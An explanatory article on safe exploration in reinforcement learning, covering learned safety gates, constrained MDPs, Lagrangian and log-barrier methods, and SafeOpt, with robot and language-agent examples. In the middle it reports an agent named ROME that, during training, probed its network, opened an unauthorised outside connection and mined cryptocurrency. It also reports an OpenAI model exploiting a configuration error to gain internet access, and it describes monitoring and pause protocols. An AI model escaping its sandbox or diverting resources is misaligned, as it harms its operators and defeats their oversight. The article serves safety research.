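# Safe exploration with learned safety models in the training of robot and language policies

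## Trial and error, and what a learned safety gate does

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without doing serious harm while it learns. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score for the outcome and adjusts itself to score higher next time. The problem is clearest with robots, which can break things. It also applies to language models, now that developers train them by the same method and give them access to working computers. One remedy is to add a second learned model that predicts harm and a rule that uses the prediction to allow or block each action before the first system takes it.

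### Learning from reward

A wheeled robot has to carry parcels along a corridor that runs past an open stairwell. At each moment the robot is in some state (its position, heading and speed), its sensors deliver an observation, and its policy, usually a neural network, picks an action such as a speed for each wheel. The world moves to a new state and a reward comes back, say one point per metre gained towards the delivery desk. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time $t$ is

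$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A fall down the stairs lowers this sum only by the metres that the robot no longer covers afterwards. The sum leaves out damage to the robot and harm to anyone on the steps below. Designers who care about these record a second number, called the cost, which might be 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Keeping cost separate from reward lets them set a limit on harm, stated exactly as a mathematical constraint, instead of deciding how many parcels are worth a fall.

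The same loop trains a language model that works at a command line, the text window through which programmers control a computer. The policy is the language model, an action is a command, the observation is whatever the computer prints back, and the reward might be 1 if a program passes its tests. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open coding agent named ROME, divides this training into stages. In the rollout stage, the model issues commands and reads the results over many turns until the episode ends. A scorer then gives the whole record a single number, and a training step uses the scores to change the model's weights. The cycle repeats with the new weights. ROME's developers built their system to run tens of thousands of these practice environments at once, far more than any staff could watch.

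Both learners need exploration, which means trying behaviour whose result nobody yet knows. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. Language models explore by sampling each piece of text from a probability distribution, so two attempts at the same task soon diverge. Training then reinforces whichever attempt scored better.

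### The problem as stated in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem is how to ensure that exploratory actions do not have bad or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh what the learner gains by exploring. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

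"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes safe exploration from accidents in which the designer has written down the wrong goal. In safe exploration, the goal may be correct, and the robot would leave an electrical outlet alone if it had the right beliefs about outlets. It lacks the data to form those beliefs, and the obvious way to get that data is to have the accident.

Amodei and colleagues contrasted Atari video games, where a bad move loses some points, with robot helicopters and industrial control systems, where a bad move can destroy the machine or leave it in a state it cannot get out of. Random exploration does nothing to avoid such states. They argued that more sophisticated exploration may be worse, because a learner that consistently follows one bad plan can get into deeper trouble than one that acts at random.

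Several of the remedies they surveyed already look like gates. A quadcopter high above the ground may try anything, because there is time for a person or another policy to rescue it. A learner with a trusted policy and a model of the environment may dive towards the ground so long as the trusted policy could still pull out of the dive. A human could approve each risky action, though the actions may come too often or too fast for that. These remedies depend on already having a known safe region, a model of the environment or a person with enough time to review actions. A learned safety model is an attempt to use data to supply whichever of these is missing. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers adapt language agents, still lists safe exploration among the open challenges for training that learns from the current policy's own attempts.

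### When a trial can do harm

In a simulator, the wheeled robot can fall down the stairs a million times and use up only some computing time. Amodei and colleagues recommended doing as much exploration there as possible, but expected that some would always have to happen in the real world, since no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that every attempt on a real robot uses up time, equipment and often human effort, and that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot in a position where it cannot continue its original plan.

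Training a language model that only writes text is closer to training a robot in a simulator than in the real world. The model's replies usually go to a scoring program and then into a log, so a dangerous reply hurts nobody unless someone reads or uses it. Amodei and colleagues made the same distinction between systems that only make recommendations to people and systems that act on the world directly. A tool call, a command or request that another program carries out, is more like a physical robot's action because it can delete files or send data to a stranger. Developers therefore run agents in training inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should make a bad command as harmless as a simulated fall, provided its effects stay inside the sandbox.

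*Let It Flow* reports that the first sign of trouble in ROME's training came from a cloud firewall rather than the training curves. Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time, and when the team matched the firewall's timestamps against the training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started those steps itself. It had probed the network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted processors from training to mining. The model had not been prompted to do any of this,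 and its tasks did not require it.

*Let It Flow* is the developers' own account. They inferred from logs, without a controlled comparison, that the conduct emerged as a side effect of optimising an agent with tools. The facts that matter for safe exploration are less open to doubt: the harm happened during training, and equipment unrelated to the reward raised the alarm after the commands had run. The team responded by building training tasks with hidden security pitfalls and pairing them with clean solutions. This changes the policy's behaviour but adds no check to block a harmful command before it runs.

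The case reached a general audience in March 2026 through Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). A similar case followed in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

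### Safety models, gates and where the gates go

A safety model is a model trained on data to predict whether a state, an action or a text is harmful or will lead to harm. For the corridor robot, it could be a network that takes the camera image and the proposed wheel speeds and returns the probability of a fall in the next five seconds. A gate is a rule for acting on the prediction, such as braking if the probability exceeds 2%. Depending on its design, a gate may allow, replace, reject or scale down whatever it checks.

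The threshold trades off false acceptances, which are harmful actions that the gate lets through, against conservatism, the degree to which the gate blocks behaviour that would have been safe. With a threshold of zero, the robot would never fall, but it would not deliver any parcels either. During training, conservatism also limits the data collected, because a blocked action yields no data about what it would have done.

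Designers can put a gate at different points in training. The tightest gate checks every action. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that such a gate has to look ahead because, as control engineers know, an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to states from which no later action avoids disaster. A robot rolling at full speed a metre from the stairs has not fallen, but it may no longer be able to stop. A safety filter detects such actions in advance and modifies them. The paper extends this idea to conversation with the example of an AI system that changes its advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user microwaves the wrong one.

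A gate can also assess a whole trial before it starts. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns how the world responds to actions, samples several versions of the world that are plausible given the data so far, and looks for a policy that meets the safety limits in every one. If the data leave open whether a robot's brakes are good or poor, the policy has to be safe with poor brakes. At a much larger scale, the trial is an entire training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes learned classifiers that inspect the internal activity of the company's stronger models whenever they train with tools. The classifiers check every token, the small unit of text a model produces, and suspicious cases go to more compute-intensive automated investigators. If the most serious kind of alert reaches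 staff and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Because concerning activity can begin before the alert and continue until the pause, this gate does more to limit how long harm continues than to prevent the first instance.

The training update offers a third place. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already mentioned methods that accept a policy change only if it is good with high probability. A recent and very concrete acceptance rule appears in *Enmo Safety* (2026), where a language model reads a batch of failures and proposes one change at a time to a set of safeguards. The system keeps the changed version, the child, only if

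$$\text{unsafe}(\text{child}) \le \text{unsafe}(\text{parent}) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{refusal}(\text{child}) \le \text{refusal}(\text{parent}),$$

where the first quantity counts unsafe answers and the second counts refusals of harmless requests. Without the second condition, an update that made the model refuse everything would pass. A rejected change leaves no trace, since the system restores the old files exactly. The changes here are to written rules and a safety prompt and leave the model's weights alone, but a developer could put the same test to a weight update.

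The last stage is the release of the finished policy. Gao and colleagues treat new robot weights as candidates that need validation before release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security for agents, recommends testing each new version against a collection of past failures, then exposing it to real traffic in stages, with automatic rollback if it misbehaves. The survey notes that this slows improvement, and suggests strict gates for high-impact tools and looser ones for read-only assistants. A release gate protects users, but it would not have protected the servers on which ROME was training, because it applies only after training.

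### Why not a penalty, or a plain rule?

The simplest alternative to a gate is to subtract the cost from the reward, so that the learner maximises $r - \lambda c$ for some penalty weight $\lambda$. Suppose a shortcut along the edge of the stairwell saves time worth 2 points and carries a 1-in-100 chance of a fall. With a penalty of 100 points per fall, the shortcut gains 2 points and loses 1 on average, so the best policy takes it and falls about once in a hundred trips. With a penalty of 300, the average loss rises to 3 points and the best policy avoids the shortcut. But if the penalty is the learner's only source of information about the risk, it has to fall to discover it.

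*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment comparing learners with and without a shield, which in this literature means a gate on single actions. The learner without one was generally less safe despite a strong penalty for bad outcomes, especially in two of the test environments, because frequent ordinary rewards outweighed the occasional penalty. A larger penalty might have outweighed those rewards, so the result shows that a designer can easily set a penalty too low, not that penalties must fail. The shield also depended on experience, because it relied on an estimated model of the environment. It first updated that model after 1,000 episodes, and reward then dropped before the policy adapted to the new restrictions.

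The other alternative is a rule that an engineer writes by hand. Amodei and colleagues described a helicopter that overrides its policy with a fixed climbing manoeuvre whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such a rule needs no training data, and anyone can read it. They wrote that it works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but doubted that anyone could list every possible failure of an agent running a power grid. Similarly, a list of forbidden commands for an agent using a command line covers only the ones its author thought of. A learned safety model can generalise from examples to cases that nobody listed, but its judgement depends on what those examples contained. Amodei and colleagues warned that learned safety checks "may fail silently and unpredictably" on data unlike their training data. The two approaches can overlap, as in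 *Enmo Safety*, where a language model writes explicit rules that people can read.

### When the data no longer match

An input is in distribution for a model if it comes from the same probability distribution as the model's training data, and out of distribution if it does not. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has no agreed precise definition, but illustrate the idea with a delivery drone. The drone's vision model learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Its motors also wear, so a learned model of how the drone responds to commands becomes dangerously inaccurate. Adding night images to the training data would fix the vision model, because the correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night. Motor wear, however, can make a manoeuvre unsafe even though the training data correctly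 recorded it as safe.

Wibowo and colleagues sort such changes by where in the interaction they start. Four kinds matter most for safety gates, and each can occur in both running examples.

| What changes | Robot near the stairwell | Agent with a command line |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Training finds a faster route closer to the edge | Training finds sequences of commands that the safety model's examples lack |
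| The dynamics | Worn brakes or a wet floor lengthen the stopping distance | A software update alters what a familiar command does |
| The sensors | Dirt covers part of the camera lens | A tool starts to cut off its output |
| The task or the safety rule | The robot now carries hot liquid past people | The operator forbids network access that earlier tasks allowed |

Unlike the other changes, a change of policy can occur without anything changing outside the learner. Wibowo and colleagues describe a loop in which data shape an estimate of which actions are good, the estimate guides the next policy, and that policy visits different states from those in the data. They don't count this as a change in the environment, which is fair because the corridor stays the same. The distinction hardly matters for the gate, because successful training leads the robot to drive fast near the edge, and a safety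 model that learned from cautious early driving then has to evaluate that behavior.

A safety model would be more useful if it could estimate its epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. A neural network's ordinary confidence score is a poor measure of this. Sinha and colleagues note that classifiers are often wrong with high confidence on out-of-distribution inputs, and that a model can also do badly on rare inputs from its training distribution because it was trained on too few of them.

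Success under one kind of change does not guarantee success under another. A gate that still stops a robot in time when the robot's brakes are worn may miss the stairs when the camera lens is dirty. In the benchmarks and small grid-world experiments that Wibowo and colleagues examined, the ranking of learning methods depended on which component had changed, and no method was best in every case. None of the studies they selected for closer mapping had tested a change in the sensors.

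## Limiting average harm and keeping every trial safe

The standard way to write a limit on cost into the learning problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an ordinary decision problem with one or more cost functions added, each with its own limit. With a single cost $c$ and a limit $d$, the learner has to solve

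$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost. A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. The expectation averages over everything random in an episode, including the policy's own choices and the world's responses. The limit therefore applies to the average over many episodes, and no single episode has to respect it.

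### What an average limit permits

Suppose the corridor robot's cost is the number of seconds it spends in a marked strip beside the stairwell, and the limit is an average of 2 seconds per trip, ignoring the discount. A designer could instead limit the probability of failure, for example by letting at most 5% of trips exceed 5 seconds in the strip. A per-step limit is stricter still and forbids the robot from ever entering the strip. The table applies all three limits to two policies, taking ten trips as typical of each.

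| Test | Erratic policy: nine trips at 0 s, one at 15 s | Steady policy: every trip at 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 2 s | Pass (1.5 s) | Fail (3 s) |
| At most 5% of trips above 5 s | Fail (10%) | Pass (0%) |
| Never in the strip | Fail | Fail |

The erratic policy passes the average test because its nine clean trips offset a very bad one. For the same reason, a limit on average harm allows rare disasters. If a fall counts as 1 unit of harm and the limit is 0.01 per trip, a policy that falls once in a hundred trips meets the limit, however many trips it makes.

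Cost limits in research benchmarks can be high. *ROSARL* (2023) uses the usual limit of 25 for its constrained baselines in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. If each step in a hazard costs 1, this limit allows an average of up to 25 such steps per episode.

Algorithms that enforce a limit at every step can do much better on this measure. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares one such algorithm and two CMDP methods with unconstrained reinforcement learning. The CMDP methods had 1.59 and 1.05 times the unconstrained method's cost per episode in one task, and 0.34 and 0.55 times in another. The per-step algorithm had zero cost in both tasks and earned slightly more reward than the unconstrained method. The comparison slightly disadvantages the CMDP methods, which aim to keep average cost below a limit rather than at zero.

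There is also a way to score safety that stops good moments from offsetting bad ones. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, start from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and define the value of a state as

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\ell(s_t).$$

A state's safety value is the smallest safety margin along the path ahead under the safest available policy. If it is negative, every policy eventually breaks the constraint from that state. A safety critic can estimate such a value for each state and action.

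These tests do not specify when the limit has to hold. The CMDP formula describes the policy that training should end with, and policies tried along the way may far exceed the limit. Training-time safety is the stronger requirement that every policy run during training meets the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) counted unsafe episodes during training separately from performance at deployment, and found that intervening on individual actions led to far fewer unsafe training episodes than two CMDP methods did.

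### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian or primal-dual method. It subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda$, like an ordinary penalty, but adjusts the weight during training. The designer chooses the limit $d$, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that makes the policy meet it. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average reward and cost.
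2. Change the policy in the direction that increases $J_r-\lambda J_c$.
3. Change the weight, called the multiplier, according to $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(J_c-d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment.

The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. If the process settles, the multiplier ends at the value for which the best policy just meets the limit.

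Suppose the corridor robot earns 2 points for each second it spends in the strip, because its route is shorter. Its net gain per second is then $2-\lambda$. Suppose also that each policy update changes the average time in the strip by $2-\lambda$ seconds. The limit is 2 seconds, $\alpha$ is 1, and training starts with an average of 1 second in the strip and a multiplier $\lambda$ of 1.

| Update | Multiplier during the update | Average time in the strip afterwards | Multiplier afterwards |
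|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 s | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 s (over) | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 s (over) | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 s | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 s | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 s | 1 |

The cycle repeats every six updates. At update 2 the penalty is still too low, so the robot goes over the limit. The multiplier then reaches the correct value of 2, but overshoots because the robot is still over the limit. By update 5 the penalty is too high and the robot is more cautious than it needs to be. The average over the cycle is exactly 2 seconds, so the process meets the limit on average even though a third of its policies break it.

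Smaller steps and diminishing returns usually make the swings smaller than in this example. But a multiplier that starts too low rises only after the algorithm has measured excess cost, so violations must occur before it is corrected.

### Predicting the cost of an update

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues aimed to keep every policy during training within the limit, or close to it. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), was an early method for screening training updates. It estimates the harm a new policy would cause before adopting it.

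The difficulty is that nobody knows the cost of a policy that has not yet run. CPO estimates it from data that the current policy $\pi_k$ collected. It accepts only a new policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d
\quad\text{and}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The advantage $A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of doing what the current policy normally does there. The estimate uses the states that the current policy visited, but a changed policy will visit others. So the condition on $\bar D_{KL}$, which measures how much the action probabilities change, keeps the new policy close to the current one. Achiam and colleagues call the set of allowed policies a trust region.

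They proved that the cost after an update is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. The bound can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it allows an excess of about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee is empty for these values. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that strictly keeps to the limit, but they expected its steps to be too small for practical use, and CPO is an approximation to it.

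CPO trained neural networks with thousands of parameters on simulated walking robots. But the current policy can drift so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraint. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) addresses this with an update that improves the reward and then projects the result onto the nearest policy that meets the constraint, so every update has a solution.

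### SafeVLA: an average limit for general-purpose robots

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns robot movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to such models. They started with a policy that had learned by imitation and trained it further in simulated homes, using 150,000 indoor scenes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both.

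Each unsafe event added 1 to the cost. The five kinds of event were getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in tight corners, hitting something the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. The researchers set the limit at 20% of the cost that a policy reached when trained for the task alone. For finding an object, this limit was about 2.3 events per episode. The table gives success rates and average costs.

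| Task | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.36 | 75.0%, cost 4.76 | 86.5%, cost 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.08 | 91.8%, cost 7.50 | 92.8%, cost 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, cost 43.36 | 45.0%, cost 18.19 | 63.7%, cost 8.08 |

Summed over the tasks, the Lagrangian method cut the cost by 83.58% compared with training on the task reward alone, with slightly higher success. In a further test with several fixed penalties, none that met the cost limit matched its success rate. The Lagrangian method also eliminated the worst episodes, those with a cost above 10, although a limit on average cost does not require this. When Zhang and colleagues trained in single rooms without the hazards, the cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.85 to 5.01, because a cost limit has little effect on hazards that the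 robot rarely meets in training.

A cost of 1.85 meets the limit but still means nearly two unsafe events per episode. Tayal and Nambi later retested the method on a navigation task from the same benchmark and counted a run as successful only if it had no violations. The average cost was almost the same, at 1.82, but the success rate was 59%. If the two tests are comparable, roughly three in ten of the runs that Zhang and colleagues counted as successes included at least one unsafe event. *VLSA* (2025) makes the related objection that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary when the robot runs.

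Tayal and Nambi also tested whether the penalty itself was the problem. They trained a simulated wheeled robot twice with the same safety critic. One version subtracted a Lagrangian penalty, and the other used the critic as a gate that switched each update between improving the reward and restoring safety. The gated version succeeded in 54% of runs with a cost of 6.90, compared with 33% and 7.80 for the penalty version. In this test, the gate improved task success more than safety, and both versions remained far from zero cost.

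During SafeVLA's training on object finding, the average cost usually fell below the limit within about a million steps and then stayed there. The cost was much steadier than in the corridor example, but it could still be over the limit for up to a million steps. A physical robot making one movement a second would need more than eleven days to complete that many. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by finishing training in simulation before they put a policy on a real two-armed robot.

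*SafeDojo* (2026) runs the trial and error inside a learned video model and applies the Lagrangian method to predicted collisions. It limits the average predicted cost of the 16 riskiest steps in each imagined attempt. In one test, the selected policy had a predicted cost of 0.101 against a limit of 0.2, but *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this does not establish that the policy meets the original constraint in deployment. The Lagrange multiplier can respond only to harm that the cost signal registers. On the benchmark's first level, the method completed 64.5% of tasks and 53.25% without a collision, so about one in six completed tasks still involved contact with an obstacle. SafeVLA's method completed 45% without a collision in the same test. On a second level with obstacles in new places, the two methods had nearly the same collision-free completion rates, at 49.62% and 49.50%.

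### A penalty that grows before the limit

The log-barrier method changes the objective so that the policy meets resistance while it is still safe. Let the margin $m$ be the distance between a policy's expected cost and the limit. The method maximises

$$J_r+\eta\log m,$$

where $\eta$ is the barrier weight. As the margin shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without bound. The push away from the limit is the derivative of the barrier term, $\eta/m$. With a weight of 0.1, the push is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 2 at a margin of 0.05.

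For the corridor robot, each extra second in the strip earns 2 points, so the robot would settle where the reward and the barrier balance, at an average of 1.95 seconds, 0.05 below the limit of 2. A smaller barrier weight would let it settle closer to the limit, with less room for error.

The method has to start from a policy that is already inside the limit, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. It also needs short steps, because the push is weak at a margin of 0.5 and one large update could carry the policy over the limit. Finally, it needs a good estimate of the margin, since mistaking 0.05 for 0.10 halves the push near the limit, where the robot needs it most.

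### Keeping every training policy inside the limit

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with these difficulties when people's judgments are the only information about harm. In this kind of training, a language model writes answers, people judge them, and the judgments guide the next update. The CMDP maximises expected helpfulness while keeping one or more expected harmlessness scores above their thresholds. The margin is each score minus its threshold.

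Their definition of safe exploration requires every policy that the algorithm runs to collect data to satisfy all the constraints, including policies that never become the main model. Their algorithm learns which way to change the model by making small random changes to its parameters and having people compare the results. Evaluators therefore also read answers from these altered models, which could be unsafe even when the main model is safe.

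The algorithm needs a starting policy that is known to meet every threshold with some margin. Chen and colleagues suggest a model that has undergone supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.

1. The current model answers a batch of prompts, and several evaluators judge whether each answer is acceptably harmless. The algorithm converts the share of positive judgments into an estimated margin, assuming a known relation between an answer's score and the probability of a positive judgment.
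2. It subtracts an allowance for estimation error to get a lower confidence bound. An estimate of 0.20 with an allowance of 0.08 becomes 0.12. With a barrier weight of 0.05, this raises the push from 0.25 to about 0.42, so uncertainty makes the algorithm more cautious.
3. Altered models answer prompts from the same batch, using the same random numbers as the current model. Two answers then differ only if the change in parameters made a difference, which reduces noise. Evaluators say which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless, and the algorithm combines these comparisons into a direction for the update.
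4. The algorithm limits the length of the update so that no margin can lose more than half its value.

The limit on length in the last step is

$$\text{step length}\le\frac{\underline m}{\sqrt{M\,\underline m}+2\bar\beta},$$

where $\underline m$ is the lower bound on the margin, $\bar\beta$ is a cautious estimate of how fast the margin changes in the chosen direction, and $M$ limits how sharply that rate can itself change. With $\underline m=0.12$, $\bar\beta=0.5$ and $M=1$, the step can be at most about 0.089 long. It can then reduce the margin by at most about 0.049, which is less than half of 0.12. A second cap keeps the step short enough for the barrier objective to improve.

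Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every main and altered policy stays strictly inside the limits throughout training. One of the proof's assumptions is that, near the boundary, some change always improves all the endangered margins at once, which could fail if two safety rules conflict. The guaranteed margin also shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. With three constraints and a barrier weight of 0.05, it is below one millionth even for the most favourable constants in the formula.

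The theorem extends the CMDP's limits on expected harm from the final policy to every policy during training. Because these limits apply to averages, a policy that meets them can still occasionally write a very harmful answer.

### What training-time safety cost in two experiments

The first experiment used a small artificial problem with six states, three actions, three constraints and 18 adjustable parameters. Chen and colleagues compared their log-barrier algorithm with a recent primal-dual method over 2,000 rounds and ten random seeds, with low and high noise in the judgments. With low noise, 66.6% of the primal-dual method's main policies were infeasible, and with high noise, 68.9% were. All of the log-barrier algorithm's main and altered policies were feasible in both settings.

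The primal-dual method's average margin in the second half of training was close to zero, so it met its limits on average while repeatedly crossing them, like the corridor robot in the table. Using shared random numbers to reduce the noise in its updates lowered the infeasible share only from 66.6% to 64.1%, which suggests that the lag in the multiplier is the main cause of the crossings.

Staying safe reduced the log-barrier algorithm's reward. The starting policy scored 3.87 and the best feasible policy 5.31. The algorithm closed about 60% of that gap with low noise and about 35% with high noise. The primal-dual method closed 94% and 87%, though partly with policies that broke the limits. Doubling the number of comparisons brought the log-barrier algorithm closer to the best policy without any violations, so it had been conservative partly because it lacked data.

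The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues froze the model and trained only eight added parameters for 300 rounds with three seeds.

| | Log barrier | Primal-dual | Helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible main policies | 0% | 43.5% | 91.7% |
| Lowest estimated margin | +0.025 | −0.512 | −1.029 |
| Final helpfulness (start: 2.39) | 2.74 | 2.94 | 3.52 |

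The lowest margin, +0.025, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.05, so a slight violation at some point is possible. But it is the lowest of 900 noisy estimates, and the margin generally settled near 0.17. Some of the primal-dual violations may also be noise. When Chen and colleagues counted only those at least two standard errors below zero, the infeasible share fell to 31.3%.

Whether the log barrier's extra safety is worth the loss in helpfulness depends on how the policies are used during training. The primal-dual method's feasible policies had an average helpfulness of 2.86, so a developer who trains in isolation, discards the unsafe versions and releases a safe one would do better with that method than with the log barrier. But if the intermediate policies interact with real users or control real tools, the unsafe versions may cause harm before the developer discards them.

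### From eight parameters to a full model

In the language-model experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated human judgments of the answers with Beaver-7B, a pair of learned reward and cost models that score helpfulness and harm. Each question went to 256 simulated evaluators, whose random errors were independent and followed exactly the relation that the algorithm assumes. Real evaluators can share a bias, and asking more of them would not average it out. If the cost model scores some kind of harm wrongly, the reported margins contain the same error.

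The algorithm also needs far more judgments than people could supply. Each round used 1,024 answers for the margins and 512 pairs for each of two kinds of comparison, with 256 evaluators judging every item. That makes about 524,000 judgments per round and 157 million for a full run. The algorithm is attractive partly because it needs no learned reward or cost model, but at this scale the evaluators would almost certainly have to be models.

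Another problem is that the step-size rule requires a constant, set in advance, for how sharply the safety margins can change. In the artificial problem, Chen and colleagues set this constant to five times the largest value they measured along the runs. A developer who must be safe from the first update cannot do the unsafe runs needed to find the constant, and would have to rely on a cautious guess or measurements close to the starting policy.

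The choice of eight parameters was deliberate, because the noise in this way of estimating a direction grows with the number of parameters $d$. For a final policy within about $\varepsilon$ of the best, the upper bound on the number of judgments grows roughly as

$$\varepsilon^{-8}+d^5\varepsilon^{-7}.$$

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the second term by 32. Increasing the number from eight to a million, which is still modest for adapting a language model, multiplies that term by about $3\times10^{25}$. Actual requirements could be much lower than the upper bound, but the experiment provides no evidence that the method would work with a million parameters.

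Chen and colleagues derived the eight parameters from pairs of answers that differed in safety or helpfulness, so the model could move mainly along directions already known to matter. When they tried more generic directions, the scores barely changed. Training all of a model's weights would let it move in many directions that nobody has examined for harm. An earlier log-barrier method avoids the $d^5$ term by using explicit reward and cost signals. But in language-model training, those signals would usually come from learned models, so the safety of every update would depend on their accuracy.

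## Expanding outward from behaviour known to be safe

The log-barrier method starts from a safe policy and takes short steps. Another family of methods also needs a safe start, but keeps an explicit set of behaviours that there is good reason to consider safe. The learner tries only behaviours in this set and fits a statistical model to the results. It adds new behaviours if the model predicts they will be safe even with a generous margin for error.

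### Predictions with error bars

Suppose an engineer wants to find the best top speed for the corridor robot. The engineer measures safety by the stopping margin, the distance left between the robot and the stairwell after braking. The engineer knows that 0.5 metres per second leaves plenty of room, but nobody has tried anything faster.

The usual model for this problem is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. Here these are all the curves that might relate speed to stopping margin. A function called the kernel sets how closely the margins at two speeds should agree, given the distance between the speeds. Each test shifts probability towards the curves that fit the result. The likely curves then lie close together near the tested speeds and spread out elsewhere. For any speed $x$, the process gives a predicted margin $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$,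 which measures epistemic uncertainty. The learner accepts a speed if

$$\mu(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x)>h,$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold and the multiplier $\beta$ sets the allowance for error.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 metres, the multiplier is 2, and the predicted margin at a given speed is 0.6 metres. If the uncertainty is 0.1 metres, the cautious estimate is 0.4 metres and the learner accepts the speed. If the uncertainty is 0.2 metres, the cautious estimate is 0.2 metres and the learner rejects the speed, although the predicted margin is the same. Tests at nearby speeds would reduce the uncertainty, and the learner would accept the speed once the uncertainty fell below 0.15 metres.

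### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm called SafeOpt on this idea. It searches a finite list of options for the one with the highest score, and no option that it tests may have a true score below the threshold. The user supplies a seed set of options known to be safe. Each round then has four steps:

1. Update the Gaussian process and compute a lower and an upper bound on each option's score. Bounds may tighten from round to round but never loosen, so an accepted option stays accepted.
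2. Accept a new option $x'$ if some safe option $x$ satisfies $\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$. Here $\ell(x)$ is the lower bound, $d$ is the distance between the options, and the Lipschitz constant $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change.
3. Among the safe options, find those that could still be the best and those that could enlarge the safe set if they scored well.
4. Test the most uncertain of these.

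If the lower bound at 1 metre per second is 0.5 metres, and the margin can change by at most 0.1 metres for each change of 0.1 metres per second in speed, the second step accepts speeds up to 1.2 metres per second. Sui and colleagues note that the algorithm can also accept options directly from the Gaussian process's bounds, as in the worked example above, which makes it less sensitive to the choice of $L$.

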